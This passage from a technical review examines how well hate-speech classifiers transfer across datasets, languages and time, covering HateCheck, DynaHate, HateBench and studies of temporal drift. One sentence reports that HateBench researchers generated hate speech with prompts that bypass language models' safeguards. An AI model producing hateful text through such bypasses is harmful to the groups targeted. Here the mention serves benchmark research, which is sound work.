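| Added to the Wikipedia comments | East-Asian Prejudice: F1 | AUC | COVID-HATE: F1 | Wikipedia: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
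| 3,000 least explicit tweets | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 least confident tweets | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 tweets | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Choosing tweets by explicitness rather than confidence raised F1 by 7 points and AUC by 12, with 1,000 fewer tweets and no loss on Wikipedia comments. The researchers used the East-Asian Prejudice test set to pick the best number of tweets, so both methods' scores on it are somewhat optimistic. That alone does not explain the advantage, because explicitness did better at five of the six sizes and about equally well at the sixth, 5,000 tweets.

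However, the test was easy for the method because 19% of the candidate tweets were abusive, far more than on most live platforms. The measure should also give harmless posts low scores, so on a live stream the method might mostly select those. Even the best mixture stayed well below the 0.94 AUC of the classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice alone. Adding all 16,000 tweets to the Wikipedia comments gave an AUC of only 0.72, so the older data evidently reduced performance.

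### How far larger models narrow the gap

For a while, better training methods did little to improve transfer to new datasets. In *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022) designed a method for unseen platforms. It favours changes to the model that help on several training platforms at once. They trained on Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, and validated on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, rather than on more data from those platforms. Over eight collections, including the Stormfront posts, the method's average macro-F1 was 65.4 out of 100, compared with 64.7 when they pooled the training data.

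Changing the underlying model made a bigger difference. An embedding model turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, and recent ones build on large language models. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several of these models on the Implicit Hate Corpus, which contains tweets from US extremist groups, using only its implicit hate speech and harmless tweets. NV-Embed, with 7 billion parameters, transferred best to other datasets. The table compares its macro-F1 (out of 100) with that of LAHN, an earlier method based on RoBERTa.

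| Test data | LAHN, trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus | NV-Embed, trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus | NV-Embed, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| SBIC (posts from Reddit and Twitter) | 64 | 77 | 87 |
| DynaHate (posts people wrote to fool a classifier) | 50 | 73 | 90 |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minorities) | 64 | 85 | 87 |

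The two models scored within a point of each other on held-out tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, but 13 to 23 points apart on other datasets. This is good evidence for Vidgen and Derczynski's advice, because a random split of the training collection would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between the models, while validation data from nearly any other source would have shown which was better.

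On ToxiGen, NV-Embed scored only 2 points below the version trained on that dataset, but the gap was 10 points on SBIC and 18 on DynaHate. Size alone does not explain its success, since Qwen3-8B, a language model of similar size fine-tuned in the same way, scored 64 on SBIC and 57 on DynaHate. The embedding models' pretraining data may have included some of the test posts, although Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of these datasets in the models' training details.

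Another approach is to train one model on nearly all the available data. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 36 English datasets converted into written questions and answers. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. Without fine-tuning, the model averaged 50.4 out of 100. Fine-tuning it only on datasets other than the one being tested raised the average to 56.4, and including the tested dataset's training examples raised it to 70.3. A dataset's own examples therefore added more than twice as much as all the other datasets combined.

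That average overstates how hard it is to recognise abuse, because many of the tasks require something more specific, such as identifying the type of sexism or writing a politer version of a comment. In five of the 17, the task is only to decide whether a post is abusive, under each dataset's own definition. On these five, the average calculated from the published scores is 67 without extra training, 73 after training on the other datasets, and 78 after also training on the dataset's own examples. Those examples add 5 points on average, and 4 on OffensEval, which covers offensive tweets in general.

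Transfer between languages varies much more. *When Does Hate Transfer?* fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. When the training and test languages were the same, macro-F1 ranged from 75 for Korean and Chinese to 96 for English. The English classifier scored 78 on French and 69 on German, compared with 94 and 90 for the classifiers trained on those languages. The Urdu classifier matched the Hindi classifier on Hindi and the Bengali classifier on Bengali. At the other extreme, the Chinese classifier scored 38 on Arabic, worse than random guessing on that test set.

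Adding data from other languages did not always raise scores. Pooling data from all 14 languages raised the score for Spanish by 5 points but lowered those for Persian and Malay by 16. Pooling only languages that had transferred well to each other raised scores by up to 6 points and lowered none. The researchers chose these groups using scores from the first experiment, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

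When they read some of the posts, they found the same divide as in the COVID-19 study. A classifier trained on Spanish recognised crude insults to feminists in Chinese but missed a post that belittled women by alluding to a Tang dynasty emperor. Larger models have therefore narrowed the gap most for general offensiveness and for some collections of implicit hate, but their performance still drops a lot where recognising abuse depends on local knowledge.

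### How much of each fall is disagreement over labels

In all these experiments, a prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the label the test dataset's annotators chose. But two datasets can label the same post differently because their definitions differ, so a classifier that has correctly learned one definition can be marked wrong under the other. The resulting drop in score looks like a failure to recognise unfamiliar abuse.

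The datasets' definitions differ. The Wikipedia annotators looked for toxicity in roughly Jigsaw's sense, which centres on rudeness. Waseem and Hovy's instructions also covered tweets that unjustifiably criticise a minority or defend sexism, which someone can do politely. Some of the sexist tweets that the Wikipedia classifier missed may therefore not have been toxic under the definition it had learned. Similarly, people labelling Founta's dataset might not have called pandemic tweets such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus" abusive, and a classifier trained on their labels would then be right not to flag them.

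Edman and colleagues report the clearest case, in which a fine-tuned model scored 80 on one HatEval task when trained with HatEval's own examples and 29 without them. The task combines two questions, one of which is whether a tweet has a target. HatEval's instructions count only individuals as targets, but the other datasets also count groups, so the model trained without HatEval's examples had learned a different rule from the one HatEval's annotators used. Part of the drop also came from the second question, because nothing in the other datasets resembled it.

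Differences in how datasets define abuse cannot fully explain these results. Removing the Wikipedia-specific comments changed no labels, yet it improved detection of all four kinds of abusive tweet. The Wikipedia classifier also caught 99% to 100% of the tweets in its most explicitly offensive topic, whichever dataset they came from. Annotators seem to agree about explicit abuse and to differ more over implicit abuse, which is also harder to recognise. It is therefore hard to tell whether a classifier misses implicit abuse because it is difficult to recognise or because the definitions differ. Labelling the same posts under both definitions would separate these causes, but none of these teams did that.

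Both causes produce wrong decisions, and an operator could detect both with a validation set drawn from the site and labelled under its own rules. More varied examples should help if the training data lacked a kind of abuse, but if the classifier has learned a labelling rule that differs from the site's, more examples labelled that way will only reinforce the error. The drops in performance in this section are also poor forecasts for any particular site, since most of the test datasets contain far more abuse than a live platform and follow rules that no site uses.

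### Harmless examples in training and validation

Swamy and colleagues also concluded from their four datasets that classifiers tended to transfer better when abuse made up a larger share of their training data. Adding harmless tweets to make a training set more realistic might therefore make transfer worse. This seems to conflict with the advice to use live data, nearly all of which is harmless.

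The evidence that a larger share of abuse in the training data helps a classifier transfer is thin. Only the Davidson dataset is mostly abusive, at more than three quarters. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the classifier trained on it scored 0.69, while the two others trained on different datasets scored 0.60 and 0.63. But on OLID it scored 0.68, below the 0.74 of the Founta classifier, whose training data was about one third abusive. The Waseem and Hovy dataset had the smallest share of abuse and did transfer worst, but it had also lost nearly all its racist tweets.

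Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko ran a more controlled test, keeping every toxic Wikipedia comment and varying the number of harmless ones. With more harmless comments, the classifier caught less of every kind of abuse but wrongly flagged fewer normal tweets. Macro-F1 was about 0.90 both with equal numbers and with ten harmless comments for each toxic one. The extra harmless comments had mainly made the classifier less likely to flag anything, which a developer can often offset by lowering the threshold. Swamy and colleagues reported accuracy and F1, which both depend on the threshold, so their results can't show whether their classifiers had learned less about abuse or had only become less likely to flag it.

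A training set needs enough abuse for the model to learn from, so a developer may reasonably make half of it abusive, but a validation set has to show how the classifier will perform in use. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abuse and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments. On a set that is half abusive, its precision is 94%. On a forum where 1% of comments are abusive, its precision is 14%, so most of the comments it flags are harmless. A developer who set the threshold on the balanced set would not discover the low precision until the classifier was running.

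The conflict is therefore with Vidgen and Derczynski's secondary suggestion, that live data might also go into the training set. A large random sample of live comments would be mostly harmless, so adding it could reduce recall. A smaller sample might still help, because the classifier would learn what ordinary conversation on the site looks like. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a classifier only on comments about Wikipedia's own business, it wrongly flagged many normal tweets, apparently because they didn't resemble the harmless examples in its training data.

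## Test sets written on purpose to expose errors

When a classifier scores poorly on another dataset, the cause is often unclear. Researchers can narrow it down by writing test posts that each contain one known difficulty and have a clear correct label.

### How HateCheck works

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) adapts functional testing, which software engineers use to check one function of a program at a time. It has a separate test for each kind of sentence that an English hate speech classifier should handle, such as threats or harmless swearing. It counts an insult to an individual, such as "You make me sick", as not hateful because the insult does not concern a protected characteristic such as race or religion, though many sites would remove it.

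The researchers began with 59 candidate functions, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions a hateful remark to oppose it, so the researchers included two functions for it. They dropped functions that depended on images, other languages or the rest of the conversation, and those, such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. That left 29 functions, 18 for hateful content and 11 for non-hateful content.

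One of the 11 is making a positive statement about a group. The researchers wrote templates such as "I love [group]" and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants", which belongs to the function for strong negative emotions. Only the verb differs, so a classifier that relies on the group's name will label both sentences the same way.

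A BERT classifier trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 89% of the 140 hateful cases expressing strong negative emotions, but it also flagged 78% of the 189 positive statements. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, flagged none of the positive statements but caught only 8% of the hateful cases. If the test had included only one of these two sets, one of the classifiers would have looked good.

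Five trained annotators checked each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of cases. Röttger and colleagues removed the rest, along with all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

### What the first classifiers got wrong

Besides SiftNinja and the Davidson classifier, Röttger and colleagues tested a BERT classifier trained on Founta's tweets and Perspective's identity attack score, with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

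| Function | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Hateful | 87 | 76 | 100 | 5 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71 | 61 | 85 | 0 |
| Spaces between letters | Hateful | 44 | 38 | 74 | 23 |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Positive statement about a group | Not hateful | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |
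| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Negated hate ("We shouldn't let [group] suffer") | Not hateful | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| All 3,728 cases | | 63 | 60 | 77 | 33 |

Perspective had the best overall accuracy but did worst on negated hate and counter-speech. Mistakes like these hurt the people a moderation system is supposed to protect, because they often reclaim slurs or respond to abuse.

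Overall accuracy on HateCheck means little because 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that flagged every case would score higher than both BERT classifiers. Each result also depends on the threshold used for flagging a case.

The results for individual functions are much more useful to a developer. On held-out tweets from their own training collections, the two BERT classifiers had almost the same macro-F1, 0.71 and 0.70. A developer could not have learned from those scores that one of the classifiers flagged most positive statements about protected groups.

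The templates also test how well a classifier covers each group, because the sentences differ only in the group they mention. The Davidson classifier was right on 35% of the template cases about women and on 69% to 74% of those about every other group. The Founta classifier was right on only 37% of the cases about disabled people. Perspective's accuracy was about 80% for every group. The Davidson and Founta classifiers are both BERT models with the same design, so the difference between them must come mainly from their training data.

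### Functional tests in other languages

Moving these tests to another language takes more than translating the sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

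*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts chose the protected groups using each country's laws, so the Philippine and Vietnamese tests include people living with HIV. Language models helped translate 655 templates into each language, and native speakers corrected the results. The researchers kept 13,579 cases on which three native speakers agreed.

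They then instructed 12 language models to classify the cases. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the models.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 89 | 83 | 80 | 88 |
| Gemini (Google) | 85 | 79 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemma (Google, open) | 80 | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| DeepSeek | 74 | 66 | 67 | 77 |
| Pangea (open) | 68 | 54 | 57 | 74 |

Tagalog was the hardest language for eight of the 12 models, and Thai for the other four. Pangea's multilingual pretraining had not included Tagalog. After Ng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labelled social media posts, its Tagalog score rose from 54 to 68.

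The models did well on threats, slurs and hateful swearing. They did worst on counter-speech and also did poorly on negated hate. The English classifiers of 2020 had similar weaknesses. Fine-tuning improved the results on counter-speech in several languages, but many models still got more than half of those cases wrong. Fine-tuning also made some models worse at recognising implicit hate in Indonesian. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training posts contained plenty of open hate but few examples that require careful reading. They also say that recent language models have made detecting hate in such short texts trivial, which seems to conflict with these results.

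Because templates produce stiff sentences, the team also had a language model write 19,802 cases in more colloquial language. Native speakers checked 100 cases in each language and found that the share matching the intended function ranged from 47% in Indonesian to 70% in Thai. A classifier's failure on one of these cases is therefore weak evidence that it struggles with the function the case is labeled as testing.

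### Writing new cases against the current model

Unlike HateCheck, which is a fixed list, dynamic adversarial collection proceeds in rounds. People write posts that the current classifier gets wrong, developers retrain it on those posts, and the writers then try to fool the new version. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds with 20 trained annotators and collected 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. These entries make up the DynaHate collection used in the transfer experiments.

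The first round used a RoBERTa classifier trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. Annotators could type whatever they liked and saw at once whether they had fooled it. In the second round, they also received a list of known weaknesses to exploit. In the third and fourth, they looked for real hateful posts and rewrote them substantially.

From the second round on, half of the entries were edited copies of the others. An annotator changed as little as possible to reverse the correct label, for example by replacing a protected group with "the local council". Like HateCheck's contrasts, these pairs stop the classifier from relying on words that both versions share.

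The classifier got 54.7% of the entries wrong in the first round, then 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. These rates are a poor measure of progress. Annotators grew more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement. But the edited copies, which annotators made without seeing the classifier's response, were absent from the first round. They may have been easier to classify, which would explain part of the early drop. Comparing successive classifiers on the same held-out entries is safer, as in this table of macro-F1 scores out of 100.

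| Training data | Round 1 entries | Round 2 entries | Round 3 entries | Round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 45 | 54 | 66 | 61 |
| Plus round 1 | 90 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91 | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

Training on the first round doubled the score on other entries from that round but did not improve it on the entries modelled on real posts in rounds 3 and 4. The second round's data, though written before those entries, raised the scores on them by 14 points. Vidgen and colleagues introduced the list of weaknesses and the edited pairs together, so it is unclear which helped more. The third round's data raised scores on the fourth round by only about a point. Testing whether such training helps with language that users invent years later requires time-ordered data.

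Implicit hate remained difficult for the classifiers. Over rounds 2 to 4, they misjudged 46% of the entries that expressed hostility indirectly, compared with 18% of the threats.

Vidgen and colleagues also found that a classifier can learn the habits of the people who write its examples. In the second round, scores were high when the same annotators had written the training and test entries, but dropped substantially when the researchers held out some annotators' work. They therefore took about half of each test set from people who had written none of the training data. Developers who write validation examples in-house need to do the same.

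### Text written by language models

Older training sets contain almost no text from large language models, which can now produce hate speech cheaply. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested in *HATEBENCH* whether existing classifiers recognise it. To build HateBenchSet, they asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about a range of groups, both with and without prompts that bypass the models' safeguards. They removed the refusals, labelled the remaining 7,838 texts themselves using the United Nations definition of hate speech, and counted 3,641 as hateful.

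The eight classifiers had macro-F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.86 on the machine-written texts. All eight scored lower on posts by people on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Perspective, for example, scored 0.82 on the machine-written texts and 0.68 on the human posts. The classifiers therefore did not fail just because a machine wrote the text, though the human posts were labeled in a different project, which may account for some of the gap.

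Shen and colleagues put more weight on a difference between language models. Perspective scored 0.88 on texts from GPT-3.5 but 0.62 on those from the newer GPT-4, and OpenAI's moderation classifier dropped from 0.91 to 0.66. They conclude that classifiers struggle to identify hate speech from newer models, but Perspective's drop seems to come from false alarms. It correctly cleared 82% of the harmless GPT-3.5 texts but only 46% of the harmless GPT-4 texts, while its F1 score and the number of texts in each class imply that it caught nearly all of GPT-4's hate speech. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, often in praise of a group, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

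Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026). On the original texts, most classifiers scored within about 0.03 of the published results, and TweetHate, an open classifier trained on tweets, was again the best. The exception was one version of Detoxify, another open classifier, whose score rose from 0.73 to 0.81.

Becker and colleagues chose their own thresholds because the original paper gave none. They picked the value that maximised each classifier's F1 on the benchmark itself, so their scores are somewhat optimistic. At these thresholds, all but one of the classifiers wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, a problem that did not appear in the original results. Evidently, choosing the best threshold for a whole test set can still produce many errors for a particular group.

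They also generated new texts with the same prompts, using the original six language models and three others. GPT-4 no longer produced any hate speech, and neither did OpenAI's newer GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. Mistral-Instruct, an open model from another company, produced the most. So the evidence that newer models write hate speech that is harder to detect still comes from the old GPT-4 texts. Becker and colleagues write that classifiers do worse on newer models such as GPT-5, but researchers can measure only false alarms when a model produces no hateful texts.

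The labels for the new texts are also less reliable. GPT-5-mini assigned nearly all of them, and its labels differed from a human's on 12% of a sample of 900, mostly because it labeled harmless texts as hateful. OpenAI's latest moderation classifier scored highest on this set, and Becker and colleagues suspect this is partly because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini.

### What a good score can and cannot establish

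Purpose-written tests take little work to use once they exist. A developer can run HateCheck's short sentences through a classifier without labelling anything, and a low score on negated hate suggests a particular kind of training example that the classifier needs. A high score is less informative because, as Röttger and colleagues write, it "only reveals the absence of a particular weakness". A classifier that does well on HateCheck may still do badly on live tweets, and they recommend using it alongside held-out sets of real hate speech.

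A test can include only the forms of abuse its writers have thought of and can label with confidence. HateCheck leaves out humour, conversational context and most protected groups, and because it is a fixed set, it cannot reflect changes in language. Ng and colleagues note that a template of one or two sentences misses abuse that builds up over several harmless-looking messages, and that laws are slow to recognise vulnerable groups. Their tests also lack deliberate mixtures of languages, which are common online in the region they cover. Shen and colleagues warn that a fixed benchmark may miss new slurs and coded terms.

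These tests also do not measure how often each form occurs. Perspective misjudged 84% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. On a forum with 20 such comments out of 100,000, that rate would mean about 17 mistakes, which moderators could easily correct. A forum for people who discuss the abuse they receive might have 2,000 such comments, and nearly 1,700 mistakes. An operator can find out which situation applies only from the forum's own data. But where the form is rare, a random sample of 2,000 comments will probably contain none of it, while HateCheck has 173 examples. Operators with the resources for both kinds of test therefore have good reason to use both.

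### Why a test loses value once developers train on it

Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers write extra training examples resembling the cases their classifier gets wrong. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tried the more direct approach of training on HateCheck itself. They took BERT classifiers already trained on the Davidson or Founta tweets, fine-tuned them on part of HateCheck and tested them on the rest.

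Accuracy rose sharply when the training part included every function. To test whether the classifiers had learned anything more general, Luz de Araujo and Roth repeated the training, each time leaving out one function, one target group or one whole class of related functions. The classifiers improved on functions and groups they had not seen, but not on whole classes they had not seen, such as everything involving negation. They also got worse at classifying ordinary tweets, with a significant drop in macro-F1.

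One of the new mistakes was a tweet that asked for a scholarship and was written with a space between each letter. The extra training lowered the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, not hateful, from 98% to 1%. Every HateCheck sentence with spaced-out letters is hateful, so the classifier had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. A developer who looked only at the HateCheck score would have thought the training had succeeded.

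The same concern applies when training data only resemble a test. The accuracy of the *Learning from the Worst* classifiers on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95% over the four rounds. Vidgen and colleagues caution that the classifier weaknesses they listed for annotators in the second round are similar to those HateCheck targets. They also found 21 entries in their dataset that matched HateCheck sentences apart from capitals and punctuation. Those 21 matches are too few to explain a gain of 35 percentage points, but the similarity in targeted weaknesses might explain a good part of it.

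## Tests that train on the past and predict the future

Random splits ignore time, so some researchers use a time-ordered split instead. They choose a date, train on posts from before it and test on posts from after it.

A random split lets a classifier train on vocabulary from the same period it is tested on. Suppose a dataset covers one year, and a new insult spreads in October. If 70% of the posts are randomly assigned to the training set, it will include about 70% of the posts with the insult, so the classifier will have already learned the insult when it is tested on the rest. A classifier deployed in September would have had no such examples.

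Drift can be gradual or abrupt. Slang and topics change gradually, so a classifier's performance falls a little each month and its operator has time to notice. But a pandemic or an election can change what people write about within weeks, and then even last month's validation set may be misleading.

A time-ordered test cannot separate the effects of new moderation rules from those of new language, because both affect the later labels. To separate them, moderators would have to relabel some old posts under the current rules and count how many labels change. Some published estimates of decay also depend on changes in the share of posts that are abusive.

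### Italian tweets, 2018 to 2019

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, studied the problem for Contro l'odio, a website that maps hate speech against migrants, Muslims and Roma on Italian Twitter. They compared a support vector machine (SVM), the type of classifier the site used, with AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT. They trained both on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets. The table shows precision, recall and F1 for the hateful class.

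| Test month | Share hateful | AlBERTo precision | AlBERTo recall | AlBERTo F1 | SVM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| October 2018 | 17.1% | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| November 2018 | 15.8% | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| December 2018 | 15.9% | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

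F1 fell by 0.23 for AlBERTo and 0.28 for the SVM, and a change in the share of hateful tweets is enough to explain both losses. That share fell by almost three quarters over the same months, which lowers F1 even if a classifier makes errors at the same rates. In September, AlBERTo caught 54% of the hateful tweets and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged 17% of the others. With those error rates and February's share of hateful tweets, its F1 would have been 0.32, and its actual score in February was 0.33. For the SVM, the same calculation gives 0.25, and the actual score was 0.26. Later papers cite the losses as evidence of rapid decay, but they don't show that either classifier had become worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

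It is also unclear whether hate speech really became rarer. Florio and colleagues suspect that the annotators became less consistent as the tweets grew less like the examples in their guidelines, which came from earlier years.

Their comparison of old and recent training data is sounder, because they tested both on the same tweets. AlBERTo had a macro-F1 of 0.68 on October's tweets when trained on only September's 1,991 tweets, about the same as when trained on the 11,009 older ones (0.67). On February's tweets, it scored 0.68 when trained on about 10,000 tweets from the previous five months, compared with 0.59 when trained on the older data.

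The age of the training data may not explain all of that difference. The recent training tweets came from the same collection as the test tweets and were complete, whereas Twitter's older interface had cut off the older training tweets at 140 characters. The updated classifier also flagged far fewer tweets. In February it caught 54% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 9% of the others, while the classifier trained on old data caught 71% and wrongly flagged 24%. Raising the old classifier's threshold would probably have narrowed the gap.

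### German newspaper comments, 2018 to 2020

Justen and colleagues had data much closer to what Vidgen and Derczynski recommend. One of Germany's largest newspapers gave them 256,173 comments that readers had submitted between November 2018 and June 2020. These included the 16,850 that moderators had rejected before publication, which do not appear in data collected from public comments.

The study compared two classifiers trained on sets of equal size. One set contained only comments from before the test period, November 2019 to June 2020. The other was a random sample from all 20 months of data, so about a third of it came from the test period. Both classifiers were tested on the same comments, none of which were in either training set. F1 was 0.590 for the classifier trained only on earlier comments and 0.632 for the one trained on the whole period, so a random split would have overstated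 performance on future comments by about 4 points.

| Test month | F1, trained on the whole period | F1, trained on earlier comments only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
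| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The difference averaged about 0.04 up to February and 0.10 from March, when the pandemic began to dominate the news, which is an example of abrupt drift. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April, and new terms such as "Maskenpflicht" (compulsory masks) appeared too. Some of the other new words were apparently the usernames of readers whom commenters often addressed, which a public dataset from elsewhere would be unlikely to contain.

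These classifiers relied on the frequencies of words and word pairs, so they could learn nothing about a word missing from their training comments. A pretrained language model might have lost less performance, since it can make more use of the rest of the sentence.

The differences between the two classifiers are more reliable than the decline in either of them. Justen and colleagues suggest that even the classifier trained on the whole period got worse because most of its training comments were old. Another possible cause is the share of rejected comments. The researchers balanced accepted and rejected comments over the whole dataset but not within each month, and their F1 seems to be an average over both classes, which would vary with that share. (In June, for example, both F1 scores are lower than the corresponding precision and recall, which is impossible for a single class.)

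The experiment also cannot show how much of the difference came from new language. If the newspaper changed its moderation rules in spring 2020, only the classifier with training data from that period could have learned the new ones.

### Why the decay ran mostly forward

In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five consecutive four-month blocks and reduced each to 5,007 comments. They trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 dropped by up to 0.31 on blocks later than the training block, but little or not at all on earlier ones.

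They attribute this asymmetry to commenters continuing to discuss old stories. Training comments from 2020 therefore contain many of the names and arguments of 2019, but comments from 2019 cannot contain words that only appeared in 2020. The researchers also found that blocks further apart in time had less similar vocabulary, but this cannot explain the asymmetry by itself, because the similarity between two blocks is the same in both directions.

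The last block, March to June 2020, may also have been harder than the others. It was the test block in four of the ten forward tests and none of the ten backward ones, so anything that lowered scores on it, such as a different share of rejected comments, would make the decay look more one-sided than it was. Only the three middle blocks have both earlier and later training data, which a fair comparison of the two directions requires.

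If the explanation is right, an operator should be careful with old validation data even when it comes from the right site. A classifier trained on comments up to June could do well on January's comments and still miss much of the abuse in July's.

### How the result depends on the dataset

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) sorted the abusive and harmless posts in each dataset separately by date, then used the first 70% of each group for training and the last 15% for testing. This kept the share of abuse in the test set the same as in a random split. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for RoBERTa on the English datasets and for versions of BERT on the others.

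| Dataset | Period | Random split | Time-ordered split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (English) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Sanguinetti (Italian) | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Pereira-Kohatsu (Spanish) | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Jiang (Chinese) | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| Founta (English) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the loss generally grows with the length of the period, but the loss on the Chinese dataset, which covers the longest period, was less than a point. How collectors found the posts may matter more. The Chinese collectors searched for general terms such as "feminism", while one of Waseem and Hovy's search terms was the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show.

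Tweets about that show began to appear in the dataset in 2015, so nearly all of them fell into the later part, where they made up most of the abuse. A version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 hate speech datasets detected 84% of the abusive tweets in the random test but only 40% in the time-ordered one. It missed hostile tweets about a contestant called Kat, but it often detected abuse containing words like "girls" or "blondes". The annotators knew Kat was a woman and labelled the hostility as sexist, but her name had rarely appeared in the classifier's training data.

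Removing words specific to the show and other topics reduced this classifier's loss from 12.9 points to 9.7. Unfamiliar names therefore explain only part of the loss, though a tweet may still be about an unfamiliar subject after its names are removed.

The researchers also tested OpenAssistant, a language model with 30 billion parameters, by asking it whether each tweet was abusive. It did not learn from the training tweets, so a difference between its two scores can only reflect the test sets. On the Waseem and Hovy data, it scored 64 on the random test and 71 on the later tweets, which contained more swearing. The later tweets were evidently no harder in themselves, so RoBERTa's drop in score must come from what its training tweets lacked.

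A developer would have chosen RoBERTa over OpenAssistant (83 to 64) using a random validation set from this dataset, but OpenAssistant over RoBERTa (71 to 66) using the latest tweets. This change in ranking supports Vidgen and Derczynski's advice more directly than the size of any drop in score. However, this is only one dataset, and its late period is unusually narrow. OpenAssistant also dates from years after the tweets, so its training text may have included discussion of the show.

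### Language models tested on different years

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Perspective, on 3,000 Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022, without training the models further. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on the hateful class fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 on the non-hateful class stayed at about 0.74. Most of the models did worse on hateful comments over time and better on non-hateful ones. The researchers infer that the models rely on older associations between words and fail to recognise newer ones.

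This is the same pattern that a falling share of hateful comments would produce. One of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, never flagged anything, which makes it possible to work out the share in each year. If q is the share of harmless comments, such a model has

F1 for the harmless class = 2q / (1 + q)

Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that the share of hateful comments fell from about 50% to 29%. If a program had flagged every comment in both years, its F1 on the hateful class would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.45 even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

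Each model's two F1 scores and these shares also determine its error rates. GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful comments in both years, and wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones in 2017 and 36% in 2022. mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use as their example of decline, caught about 49% of the hateful comments in both years. The 2017 figures rest on only about 120 comments, so they could easily be off by several points, but they show no sign that either model got worse at finding hateful comments.

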